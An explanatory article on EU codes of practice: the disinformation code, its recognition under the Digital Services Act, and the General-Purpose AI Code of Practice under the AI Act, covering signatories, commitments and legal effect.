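# EU codes of practice before the AI Act: the disinformation code, the Digital Services Act and the general-purpose AI code

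## Self-regulation, co-regulation and the EU laws behind the codes

In EU technology policy, a code of practice is a set of written commitments that companies sign voluntarily. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, usually requests the code, and the companies that will sign it usually help draft it. The Code of Practice on Disinformation (the disinformation code) has the fullest record. Online platforms and advertising groups first agreed to it in 2018, and it covers false and misleading material on social networks and search engines and the advertising that funds that material. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI code), published in July 2025, is for companies that develop models like those behind ChatGPT.

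The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 now backs the code for platforms, and the AI Act of 2024 backs the code for AI models. The hard part of the subject is how voluntary promises fit with binding law, and explaining it requires a few terms.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and statute

Under statutory regulation, a legislature writes the rules, a public authority enforces them, and anyone who breaks them faces a legal penalty. Most law works this way. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. Its publication *Self- and Co-regulation* says that the power to legislate and punish must stay with the state, and that softer methods can only complement it.

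Recital 14 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), which revised the rules for television and online video, defines self-regulation as a voluntary initiative in which companies, and sometimes unions or charities, adopt common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". They also monitor and enforce the guidelines themselves, and nobody outside the group has to check their work.

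Co-regulation lies between self-regulation and legislation, and the EU has defined it in two slightly different ways. The 2018 directive describes its minimal form as a "legal link" between self-regulation and the legislator. Public authorities may recognise the scheme, audit how it runs or help to fund it, and the state can step in if the scheme misses its objectives. An older and narrower definition comes from a 2003 agreement between Parliament, Council and Commission, which Voermans (2003) archived as *European parliament council commission interinstitutional agreement on better law-making*. Under that definition, a law must first set the objectives, entrust recognised parties with reaching them, and specify what happens if a party does not comply or the arrangement fails.

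The two definitions differ on whether the law must come before the code. The GPAI code is closer to the older definition, since the AI Act was already in force when drafting began. Companies signed the disinformation code in 2018, four years before the DSA existed, and the legal link came later. Under the 2003 definition, that code began as self-regulation and would be hard to classify as anything else, but under the 2018 definition a link added later is enough for co-regulation. Both codes fit a definition of co-regulation as an arrangement in which companies commit to rules they helped to write, while a law sets the aims and a public authority supervises.

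*The limits of internet self-regulation* (2024), a University of Salford study, traces this history from the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000. The directive protected intermediaries, the companies that carry or host other people's material, from liability for illegal content as long as they did not know of it and acted quickly once they did. It otherwise left them largely to themselves and encouraged voluntary codes, partly because European governments feared falling behind in the internet economy. The DSA kept this protection but shifted the emphasis from protecting intermediaries to demanding responsibility from them, with the Commission regulating the largest. The study concludes that the DSA is far closer to the EU's regulation of telephone companies, in which public authorities dominate, than to the self-governing internet of the early 2000s.

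That seems to clash with the European Commission (2021), which called the codes of conduct in the proposed DSA a "co-regulatory framework". Both descriptions can be right, because most of the DSA is ordinary statute and only a handful of its articles provide for co-regulation. The think tank interface describes the codes under those articles as formally voluntary, but set within binding duties in a way that can give them legal consequences in practice.

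### Why the EU chose codes for lawful content

Most disinformation is legal. *Tackling online disinformation* (2018), the European Commission policy paper that led to the first code, defines disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information that is created and spread for money or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. The definition excludes honest reporting errors, satire, parody and clearly labelled partisan commentary. A made-up story about a vaccine can meet this definition without breaking any law.

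Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to give and receive information without interference by public authorities. The Commission reasoned in the same paper that removal may be justified for illegal content, but that lawful content, even if allegedly harmful, needs different treatment. Where disinformation is also illegal, as with hate speech or terrorist propaganda, the ordinary law already applies. For lawful disinformation, the EU targeted the conditions in which falsehood spreads, such as advertising revenue, fake accounts and opaque ranking systems, and asked companies to commit to changes in those areas. Agence Europe reported that Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, defended the approach in 2020 by saying that she did not want to create a "Ministry of Truth".

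The Commission's general guidelines on law-making, which Verbruggen (2017) discusses, also list self- and co-regulation among the alternatives for officials to consider.

The obvious weakness of the free-speech argument is that a government that may not suppress lawful speech can still press a company to do it, and the company's decision may then get less scrutiny than a statute would. The EU institutions' 2003 agreement ruled out both self-regulation and co-regulation where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake, as they are in disinformation policy. A new agreement replaced it in 2016, so that restriction no longer applied when companies signed the disinformation code. Quintel and Ullrich (2018), in *Self Regulation of Fundamental Rights*, still asked whether it was wise to entrust private companies with the task that an earlier code, on illegal hate speech, had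 given them.

The Commission's 2020 assessment of the disinformation code found that companies applied it unevenly across services and countries, and attributed part of the problem to self-regulation itself. Jourová promised that year, "We will move from self-regulation to co-regulation", and the EU did so through the DSA.

The reasons for an AI code were different. Rules on how a company documents and tests a model raise the free-speech problem far less directly, and the AI Act already imposes those duties by statute. But the Act lacks detail, and formal technical standards take years to write. The code gives providers a way to show compliance in the meantime.

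### The Digital Services Act in outline

The DSA covers online services of every size, but its heaviest duties fall on the biggest. Article 33 of the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2022) sets the threshold at an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Services have to publish their user numbers. When one reaches the threshold, the Commission formally designates it, and the extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. A service that stays below the threshold for a full year loses the designation. The law has separate names for very large online platforms and very large online search engines, but the duties described below are the same for both, so "very large platform" here means either.

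Amazon and the German fashion retailer Zalando both challenged their designations. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that both lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed.

Once designated, a company has to look for the harm its own service might do. Article 34 obliges it to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The article names four groups:

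- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, among them free expression, privacy and the rights of the child;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Disinformation is not on the list, but it can contribute to risks that are. For example, a false rumour about polling stations can affect elections, and a fake cure can affect public health. The company must also analyse how deliberate manipulation of its service, for instance by automated accounts, affects each risk.

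Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the assessment identified. The measures it lists include redesigning a feature, changing the company's terms, moderating content differently, adjusting the recommendation algorithm and changing how advertisements are shown. The list also includes cooperating with other platforms through codes of conduct, which is how the disinformation code connects to the statute. The company chooses the measures, and the Commission can judge whether they are good enough.

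Article 37 also requires the company to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the DSA's duties and with any commitments it has made under a code the DSA recognises, then gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor makes recommendations, and the company has one month to set out how it will follow them or justify not doing so.

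The Commission enforces these duties against very large platforms, while national authorities supervise smaller services. The Commission can request information, open an investigation, issue preliminary findings and adopt a decision that the company broke the law. The maximum fine is 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, or 1% for supplying incorrect or misleading information. Under Article 74, the larger fine applies to breaches of the DSA, of interim orders, or of commitments that the Commission has made binding during a case. Breaking a promise in a voluntary code is not in itself grounds for that fine.

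### General-purpose models and the second meaning of "systemic risk"

The AI Act mostly sorts AI by use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* sets out four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring down to uses with little or no risk. General-purpose AI models have their own chapter. Article 3 defines them as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. Large language models are the standard example. Article 53 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models "with systemic risk" to test them, including by simulated attack,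 assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act as adopted presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Systemic risk here means a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on them. In the DSA, the term refers to the effects of a service with a mass audience, however simple its technology. Zalando has to assess systemic risk under the DSA because tens of millions of people shop there, while a laboratory with a very powerful model and hardly any customers could have to do so under the AI Act.

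OpenAI now has to work with both meanings. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a hybrid service that answers queries partly by searching the web (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI therefore has until January 2027 to start assessing ChatGPT's effects on, for example, elections or the well-being of minors. As the provider of the underlying models, it separately has to consider dangers from their capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A good assessment of one kind could easily miss most of what the other should cover.

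### The sequence of codes and laws

The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, endorsed the disinformation code as a DSA code on 13 February 2025, according to the Commission's history of the code. By then the code had been running for more than six years. The GPAI code was published about a year before the first enforcement powers began.

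| Date | Event | Legal footing at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agree a code on illegal hate speech with the Commission | Voluntary, though the content itself was already illegal |
| October 2018 | Platforms and advertising groups agree the first disinformation code | Voluntary, with no dedicated law behind it |
| 26 May 2021 | The Commission publishes guidance on strengthening the disinformation code | Voluntary, with the DSA proposed |
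| 16 June 2022 | 34 signatories present the revised disinformation code | Voluntary, with the DSA close to adoption |
| August 2023 | DSA duties start for the first very large platforms | Binding law on systemic risk, code still outside it |
| 17 February 2024 | The DSA applies in full | As above, now with rules for smaller services |
| 13 February 2025 | The Commission and the Board endorse the disinformation code under the DSA | Recognition agreed but not yet in effect |
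| 1 July 2025 | Recognition takes effect and the code becomes the Code of Conduct on Disinformation | Recognised code, open to yearly audit |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the GPAI code | Voluntary means of showing compliance with the AI Act |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties start for providers of new general-purpose models | Binding duties, no fines yet |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers start | Binding duties with fines |

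The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to use this office to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models, and restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers for four months, so it has had very little time to build a record of using them.

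Under the 2018 directive on audiovisual media, a good code needs a "legislative backstop", specific targets, independent monitoring and effective enforcement. Both codes now have the backstop, a law held in reserve in case the voluntary route fails. Whether they have the other three depends on what companies and regulators do. That includes how easily signatories can leave, who checks their compliance and what happens when they fail to comply.

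## What companies agree to when they sign

The most useful way to define a commitment is by what the signatory has to do, or stop doing, because it signed. A platform that promises to take disinformation seriously may not have to change anything. If it promises to publish the number of adverts it blocked in each EU country, it has to collect the figures, and anyone can check whether it published them.

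Platforms and advertising groups wrote the 2018 disinformation code themselves, in general terms. The 2022 revision is far more detailed, but each signatory chooses which parts to accept. Outside experts drafted the general-purpose AI code, which companies accept or refuse chapter by chapter.

### The 2018 code and its critics

In the spring of 2018 the Commission convened a forum on disinformation with two groups. A working group of platforms and advertising bodies drafted the code. The Sounding Board, made up of broadcasters, press publishers, fact-checkers, consumer groups and academics, could comment on the text but not vote on it. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the code that October, along with several advertising associations. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020.

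The code covered five areas:

- the placing of adverts, so that sites spreading disinformation would earn less;
- political and issue-based advertising, which users should be able to recognise as such;
- the integrity of services, meaning action against fake accounts and bots;
- tools to help users judge what they see;
- support for researchers.

The Sounding Board unanimously rejected the text that September, before anyone had signed it. Its opinion said the text had no common approach, clear commitments, measurable objectives or means of enforcement, and concluded that the platforms had not produced a code of practice. Some members had their own disputes with the platforms (press publishers compete with them for advertising), but the text supports the main complaint. On adverts, for instance, signatories promised to have policies that would disrupt the income of accounts that misrepresent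 themselves, but the code did not say by how much or by when. An annex listed policies that the companies already had, so a signatory could do much of what it had promised by carrying on as before.

Two official reviews in 2020 reached similar conclusions. The European Regulators Group for Audiovisual Media Services (ERGA), the network of national media regulators, had tried to monitor the code country by country. It reported in May that the measures were too general, that the platforms supplied too little national data for regulators to check them, and that some important services had never signed. In September, the Commission's own assessment found the uneven application described earlier, gaps in what the commitments covered, and no agreed performance indicators. It also found that signatories had no shared definitions, so two companies reporting on fake accounts might be counting different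 things.

The European Commission nonetheless describes the 2018 code as an effective tool for limiting the spread of disinformation, including during elections and the coronavirus pandemic. It is hard to see how anyone could have established that at the time, given what the Commission's own assessment found about indicators. The code brought companies into regular contact with officials and may well have helped, but it was not written so that anyone could measure how much.

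### From the 2021 guidance to the 2022 code

In May 2021 the Commission published guidance on how to improve the code. It wanted more signatories, commitments suited to each signatory's size and role, key performance indicators, a public website showing what companies had done, and a permanent body to keep the text up to date. It also wanted the code to deal with misinformation, which people spread without meaning to deceive.

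The signatories still drafted the new code, starting in June 2021 and presenting it a year later. Most of the Commission's requests are recognisable in it. The *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, as the 2022 text is now called, uses "disinformation" to cover misinformation, influence operations and foreign interference as well as disinformation proper. Its chapter on advertising opens by quoting the guidance on the need to cut the revenue of those who spread falsehoods. In a new chapter on fact-checking, platforms promise to extend fact-checking to every EU country and language and to work towards paying fact-checkers fairly.

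At that stage, the European Commission said that it did not endorse the code, though it considered that the text as a whole met the expectations in its guidance. It said the signatories themselves were responsible for choosing commitments and making them work.

The 2022 code had 44 commitments and 128 measures. Each commitment is a general promise, and the measures under it are the specific steps for keeping it. The 2025 version is almost unchanged, but it has 43 commitments because the signatories removed one on audits. The European Commission's *2022 Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2022) called the commitments "precise", which is true compared with the 2018 text.

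Membership also grew. There were 34 signatories at the launch, more than twice as many as in 2018, and 42 by February 2025. Most of the 42 have no large service of their own and take part to help counter disinformation or monitor the platforms. Only six are large platforms or their advertising arms, and they belong to four corporate groups: Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Four more are smaller platforms, such as the video site Vimeo and the Czech search engine Seznam. Eighteen are fact-checkers, campaign groups or research organisations, and nine supply technology or ratings, among them Adobe and NewsGuard. The other five come from the advertising industry or represent internet companies.

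Trade associations have also signed the code, but under its terms they take on no obligations on behalf of their members. They only have to tell members about the code and encourage them to join it or respect its principles.

### Choosing from the menu

Under the code, each signatory accepts the commitments and measures that are "relevant and pertinent" to its services, because the signatories are too varied for a single list of duties. A fact-checking charity, for example, sells no advertising space, and a firm that rates websites has no recommendation algorithm to redesign. The 2018 code had a looser version of this rule, under which companies took on the commitments that matched their products and their role in the market.

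A signatory lists the commitments and measures it accepts for each of its services in a subscription document, so Google can accept one set for YouTube and another for Search. A signatory that leaves one out as irrelevant must explain why in the same document. It has six months after signing to implement what it accepted.

Companies that don't run a very large platform get easier terms. They can accept a commitment but propose their own, more modest measures for meeting it, or a plan to meet it gradually. They also report on a simpler template. The other signatories are supposed to review these adapted measures regularly to make sure they still fit with how the code works.

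In practice, the signatory decides which measures are relevant. A company that wants to change its subscription document must share a draft and discuss it with the other signatories, but it does not need anyone's approval. The code's wording is also looser for later changes. Signatories first choose measures based on what is relevant and pertinent, but for later additions and removals the code adds the word "practicable". Outsiders can argue about whether a measure is relevant to YouTube, because that is at least partly a matter of fact. Whether it is practicable depends on cost and engineering effort, which the company knows far better than they do. Early in 2025 the largest platforms used their freedom to revise these documents to drop many of the measures they had accepted.

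### One promise, followed down to the figures

Measure 2.3, on checking adverts, is an example of how the code turns a general aim into something a company has to publish. An advert for a sham cancer cure, for instance, might contain only a smiling patient and a link, with the false claims on the linked page.

| Layer of the code | What the signatory has to do |
|---|---|
| Commitment 2 | Prevent the misuse of its advertising systems to spread disinformation in adverts |
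| Measure 2.3 | Adapt its checks so as to stop adverts that break its own rules on disinformation, including the page that the advert leads to |
| Qualitative Reporting Element 2.3.1 | Describe the systems and procedures it uses for these checks |
| Service Level Indicator 2.3.1 | Report the number of adverts removed or blocked in each EU country, and how many people the removed ones had reached |

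The measure covers the sham cure because it applies to the linked page as well as the advert. It also requires much more than the 2018 text, under which a company only had to describe its policy. Figures for each country address ERGA's complaint. If a platform reports thousands of blocked adverts in Germany and none in Bulgaria, a Bulgarian regulator can ask why.

A company can still keep this promise without achieving much. Signatories only have to adapt their checks "as appropriate and commercially feasible", and the measure does not define either term. The checks also enforce the company's own advertising policy. Measure 2.1 requires a policy against harmful disinformation in adverts but leaves the company to write it. A platform whose policy covers health claims only narrowly could therefore let the sham cure through and still comply with Measure 2.3.

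The indicator is also hard to interpret, because a rise in blocked adverts could mean that the checks have improved or that more fraudsters are buying adverts. Readers cannot tell which without an estimate of how many bad adverts got through, and the code sets no target for either number. The Sounding Board asked for measurable objectives in 2018, but the 2022 code contains many measurements and hardly any objectives.

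A commitment can also become narrower when a law deals with the same subject. Commitment 10 concerns searchable libraries of political adverts. The DSA has since required very large platforms to keep a public repository of all their adverts, and the signatories specified in the 2025 text that Commitment 10 does not oblige those platforms to build a second one. Under the commitment, they now mostly have to report on how people use the repository the DSA requires.

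### The Task-force

The Task-force is the permanent body that the Commission asked for in 2021. The Commission chairs it, and all signatories belong to it, together with the national media regulators, the EU's diplomatic service and the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers. Much of its work is settling questions that the code left open. In 2022, for example, the signatories could not agree on how to report the amount of advertising money that still reached disinformation sites, so they gave a working group six months to recommend an additional indicator to the Task-force. Signatories also set up a rapid response system that let fact-checkers and civil-society groups alert platforms during the European elections of June 2024.

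The Task-force decides by consensus. The Commission chairs it and can steer it, but has no casting vote. Consensus gives a small fact-checking organisation the same formal weight as Google, which is unusual in technology regulation and probably helped to persuade such groups to join. It also lets a single platform block a new indicator or a stricter common definition. Subscription documents need no approval, so fact-checkers can't veto a platform's decision to drop a measure.

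### Who wrote the GPAI code

The AI Act required the AI Office to arrange for a code on general-purpose models, and this time independent experts wrote the text. The Commission appointed them from industry, academia and policy as chairs and vice-chairs, according to the chairs' statement, which the Future of Life Institute has put online with the code. The 13 experts published three drafts for comment between November 2024 and March 2025. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a July 2025 notice, counts more than 1,000 contributors, including model developers, small businesses, copyright holders and academics. Developers could comment like everyone else and also had separate workshops with the chairs, but they did not write the text, which makes the GPAI code a less typical case of co-regulation than the disinformation code.

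The finished code has three chapters, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) matches them to specific duties in the AI Act.

- **Transparency** is for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider fills in a standard form about the model, covering such things as its design, its training data and the energy used to train it.
- **Copyright** is also for every provider. It deals with how a company collects training material, including respect for machine-readable signals from websites that do not want their content copied.
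- **Safety and Security** concerns only the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. They have to write a framework for assessing and reducing dangers such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model, and then apply it.

The safety chapter has ten commitments, and the other two chapters have one each. A company signs whole chapters and cannot exclude individual measures. Someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, must sign the form, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline. A company that opts out of a chapter cannot use the code to show compliance on that subject, but its duties under the Act stay the same. A company with no systemic-risk model may sign the safety chapter if it specifies which of its models the chapter will cover.

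The AI Office chairs a Taskforce of signatories to the GPAI code, which is meant to ensure that the code is applied consistently. Only current or future model providers can sign, so campaigners and independent researchers cannot gain a seat by signing, the way they did with the disinformation code.

Commitment 8 of the general-purpose AI code's safety chapter covers who inside the company answers for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses its three measures in detail. Measure 8.1 requires the company to assign four responsibilities and describe them in its safety framework. Someone at the top, such as a board committee, oversees risk management. The managers who build and release models are responsible for the risks they create. Another person, perhaps a chief risk officer, supports and monitors those managers,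 and someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks for the board that the arrangement works. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs, and Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture".

Some of this is concrete. If no one at a laboratory holds the monitoring job, the laboratory has broken Measure 8.1, whatever its size or business model. But "appropriate" resources and a healthy culture are about as open to interpretation as commercial feasibility is in the disinformation code. Providers needed help with Commitment 8, so the Commission published the 2026 analysis more than a year after the code appeared. The analysis interprets the wording, context and purpose of Measure 8.1 to arrive at a checklist. The GPAI code is therefore not reliably more precise than the disinformation code, and it is stricter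 mainly because a signatory can't leave out measures it finds inconvenient in a chapter it has signed.

The AI Office said in 2025, however, that it would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken the general-purpose AI code if they had not implemented everything immediately after signing. It gave cybersecurity as an example of work that takes time, and said it would assume good faith in such cases. It did not specify how long signatories could take, whereas the disinformation code gave its signatories six months.

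### Who signed the GPAI code and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported on 1 August, the day before the duties began to apply, that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. The best-known model developers among them are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The other 13 are ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Aleph Alpha, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

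The European Commission's earlier list of signatories had 28 names. Eight small organisations have since dropped off, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta has been added. The Commission gave no reason on its page. Companies could sign as potential future providers, so some of the eight may have dropped off because they never developed a model. None of them was a leading developer, so the change makes little difference to what the code covers.

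The larger gaps in the list of signatories are the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, which do not appear on it, and Elon Musk's xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. When it signed, xAI said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter was an overreach.

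Meta refused to sign the code at all. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code came out. Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that Kaplan said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan also shared the fear of some European companies that the rules would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hold back businesses that build on them.

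The complaint about scope has some merit. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk, but it doesn't mention the four internal responsibilities or the risk culture described in the code. The code's defenders can reply that somebody has to say what "assess and reduce" means in practice, and that a company with a better method is free to use it. The objection about uncertainty is weaker, because a company outside the code has less certainty about what will satisfy the regulator. The European Commission expects such companies to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the measures in the code. Meta, which rejected the code, could therefore have to explain point by point how its practices differ from it. Companies outside the code may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

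Meta's absence from the code matters more now than it did in 2025. In October 2026 the company released Muse Wonder, a model that it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding, finance and legal work. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta has not said whether it will publish the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces and that others would need to run the model. A provider that releases a model under a genuinely free and open licence is exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties. However, the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and a model that matches the leaders has very probably passed the training threshold for that class. If so, publishing the weights would do little to reduce Meta's duties, and the company would still have to show compliance without the code.

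### Does choosing from a menu weaken a code?

A company that can choose its commitments will tend to pick those it already meets or could meet with little effort, and it can still call itself a signatory. Defenders of this choice reply that far fewer companies would sign a code with fixed terms, and that it is better for a platform to be bound by half of the measures than by none.

The defenders are right about the smaller and more specialised members, because fact-checkers, advertising firms and a Czech search engine could not all have signed the same 128 measures in good faith. Their presence is also useful, because fact-checkers inside the Task-force can question a platform directly.

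The evidence is much thinner for the companies that matter most to the spread of disinformation. Every large social network and search company that signed in 2022 had already joined the earlier code by 2020. Snapchat, Pinterest and Telegram were not among the 42 signatories of February 2025, and X, formerly Twitter, had left. Being able to choose their commitments did not attract the first three or keep X. It may have helped to keep the other companies in, but nobody can test that, because both versions of the disinformation code allowed it.

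The GPAI code is the closest comparison. It has fixed chapters, and most of the leading Western developers accepted all three. This may suggest that large companies will sign a code without choosing individual commitments, though these developers had reasons to sign that the platforms lacked in 2022. The AI Act was about to bind them whether they signed or not, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration even accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Given these incentives, the number of signatures is weak evidence of whether companies liked the terms.

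Meta is the most instructive case because it has faced both designs. It signed the disinformation code for Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, where it could choose individual measures. It refused the GPAI code, which lets companies choose only whole chapters, as xAI did. This contrast seems to favour letting companies choose individual measures, although Meta could have signed the GPAI code's transparency chapter alone. A finer choice might have persuaded Meta to sign, but perhaps only by letting it leave out the measures it objected to, which were probably the ones that would have changed its behaviour most.

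The main flaw of the disinformation code is that it lets signatories choose their measures without separating those that don't apply to them from those they would rather avoid. A fact-checker leaves out the advertising measures because they don't apply to it, but a platform can give the same reason for leaving out a measure it doesn't want to pay for, and nobody can overrule it. The GPAI code handles this better for its most demanding chapter, on safety, because the AI Act determines which models carry systemic risk and the Commission can decide disputed cases. A developer of such a model can decline to sign the safety chapter, but it can't escape the underlying duties by declaring them irrelevant to its business.

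## What legal recognition changes, and whether the codes are still voluntary

The consequences of breaking a promise in a code depend on the statute behind the code. A company may suffer only bad publicity, or it may lose its best evidence that it obeys the law. EU law attaches at least six effects to codes and similar texts, and those of the disinformation code differ from those of the GPAI code.

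### From a public promise to a presumption of conformity

| Legal effect, weakest first | What it means for a company | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | It risks criticism if it breaks its word | Disinformation code until 30 June 2025 |
| Possible mitigation measure | It can offer the code as part of its answer to a systemic risk, and the Commission may find that answer inadequate | Article 35 and recital 104 DSA |
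| Compliance benchmark | The Commission compares its efforts with the code | Commission policy on recognised codes |
| Means of demonstrating compliance | It can use the code to show that it meets specific legal duties | Articles 53(4) and 55(2) AI Act |
| General validity | The Commission approves the code for the whole EU by a legal act | Article 56(6) AI Act, as adopted in 2024 |
| Presumption of conformity | Regulators must assume that it complies unless they can show otherwise | Harmonised standards under the AI Act |

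A promise to follow a code has a little legal weight even without formal recognition. EU consumer law can treat a trader as misleading its customers if it advertises that it follows a code and then breaks a firm commitment in it. That rule suits a shop with a quality seal better than a free social network. Before 2025, the pressure on signatories of the disinformation code was mostly political.

Article 35 of the DSA lists measures against systemic risk, including "initiating or adjusting cooperation" with other platforms through codes of conduct. Under recital 104, "adherence to and compliance with" a code may count as an appropriate measure, but taking part in one "should not in itself presume compliance". Recitals explain an EU law and guide the courts in interpreting it, but they do not create duties of their own.

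Suppose that faked recordings of a candidate spread widely on a video platform a week before an election. The platform has signed up to and carried out every relevant measure in the disinformation code, but the recordings still reach millions of voters. The Commission can consider the platform's work under the code and still find that its measures were not effective enough for Article 35. A rival that never signed the code could satisfy the same article with its own methods.

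In its February 2025 opinion on the disinformation code, the Commission called it a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for very large platforms that adhere to and comply with it. The word "benchmark" does not appear in Article 45, the DSA's main provision on codes. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, which has signed the code, quotes the opinion in *A step towards a safer information space in Europe* (2025) but adds that the benchmark will also apply to non-signatories. Under the stricter version in Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, a platform outside the code must show that its own measures are at least as effective.

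The DSA contains no such test. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures from every very large platform, whether or not it has signed anything. An official judging two rival social networks will probably look at the code for both, but a non-signatory can argue that its methods are good enough even if they are not as good as the code's. The signatories also wrote in the preamble of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation that nobody should read the code as "interpreting" existing or future law, so it is a little odd to use it to judge what the law requires.

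The AI Act gives its code a firmer role, set out in the articles themselves. Under Article 53(4), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to show they meet their duties on documentation and copyright, "until a harmonised standard is published". Article 55(2) applies the same arrangement to the extra duties on models with systemic risk. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The chapters of the GPAI code correspond to particular duties, so a signatory knows which duties its signature helps to show it has met.

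Adhering to the GPAI code doesn't give a company immunity, and the code itself states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, assessed the code as adequate on 1 August 2025, three weeks after its publication. That assessment is the GPAI code's nearest equivalent to recognition under the DSA.

Article 56(6), as adopted in 2024, also let the Commission approve a code and give it "a general validity within the Union". The Act did not explain what this would mean for a company that had not signed, and the Commission did not use this power in its August 2025 assessment. Harmonised standards, technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, have the strongest legal effect. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with every duty the standard covers.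 A signatory of the GPAI code can offer good evidence that it complies, but the Commission does not have to presume that it does.

### How the disinformation code won recognition

The signatories wrote the 2022 code with recognition in mind. At its launch Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, linked it to the DSA, warning that very large platforms risked fines if they repeatedly broke the code and failed to deal properly with risks. Much of the later confusion about the code comes from treating these two conditions as one. By July 2024 the Commission and the national regulators on the European Board for Digital Services were urging the signatories to "proceed swiftly", Euronews (2024) reported.

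Hermanns (2025), in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, dates the signatories' formal request to October 2024. They filed the supporting documents in January 2025, which is why some accounts put the request in that month. These included updated subscription documents, which, under the code's preamble, took effect as soon as the companies submitted them. The Commission and the Board had to base their assessment on these updated versions. A platform could therefore shorten its list of commitments before the assessment, and the largest platforms did so.

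Article 45 of the DSA sets the conditions for recognition. The Commission summarised them that January in its opinion on a different code, the European Commission's *Commission Opinion of 20.1.2025 on the assessment of the Code of conduct* (2025). A code has to:

- contribute to the proper application of the DSA, without breaching other EU law such as the rules on competition and data protection;
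- set out its specific objectives clearly;
- contain key performance indicators that measure whether it achieves them;
- take due account of the interests of everyone concerned, and of citizens in particular.

On 13 February 2025, the Commission adopted its opinion on the disinformation code, C(2025) 1008, and the Board adopted a separate conclusion. Both found that the code met the conditions.

That was generous about the indicators. Signatories publish many figures about what they do, but they had not finished the structural indicators, which are supposed to show how much disinformation circulates. Article 45(3) allowed the two bodies this leniency, because it only requires them to "aim to ensure" that a code has suitable indicators. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a Brussels research group that has doubted the code from the start, objects that the published figures "measure activity rather than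 impact" and that nobody has defined what success or failure would look like. This objection is hard to answer, as the figures on blocked adverts show.

The Commission and the Board knew about the gaps. According to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*, they encouraged the platforms to finish the rapid response system quickly and extend it to all national elections and to crises. They also wanted the Task-force to discuss promptly how companies would follow up their commitments, and they wanted enough data to fill the gaps in the companies' reports and develop the structural indicators. The Board also encouraged very large platforms to use independent fact-checkers and not to rely only on automatic detection, recommendation systems or user reports.

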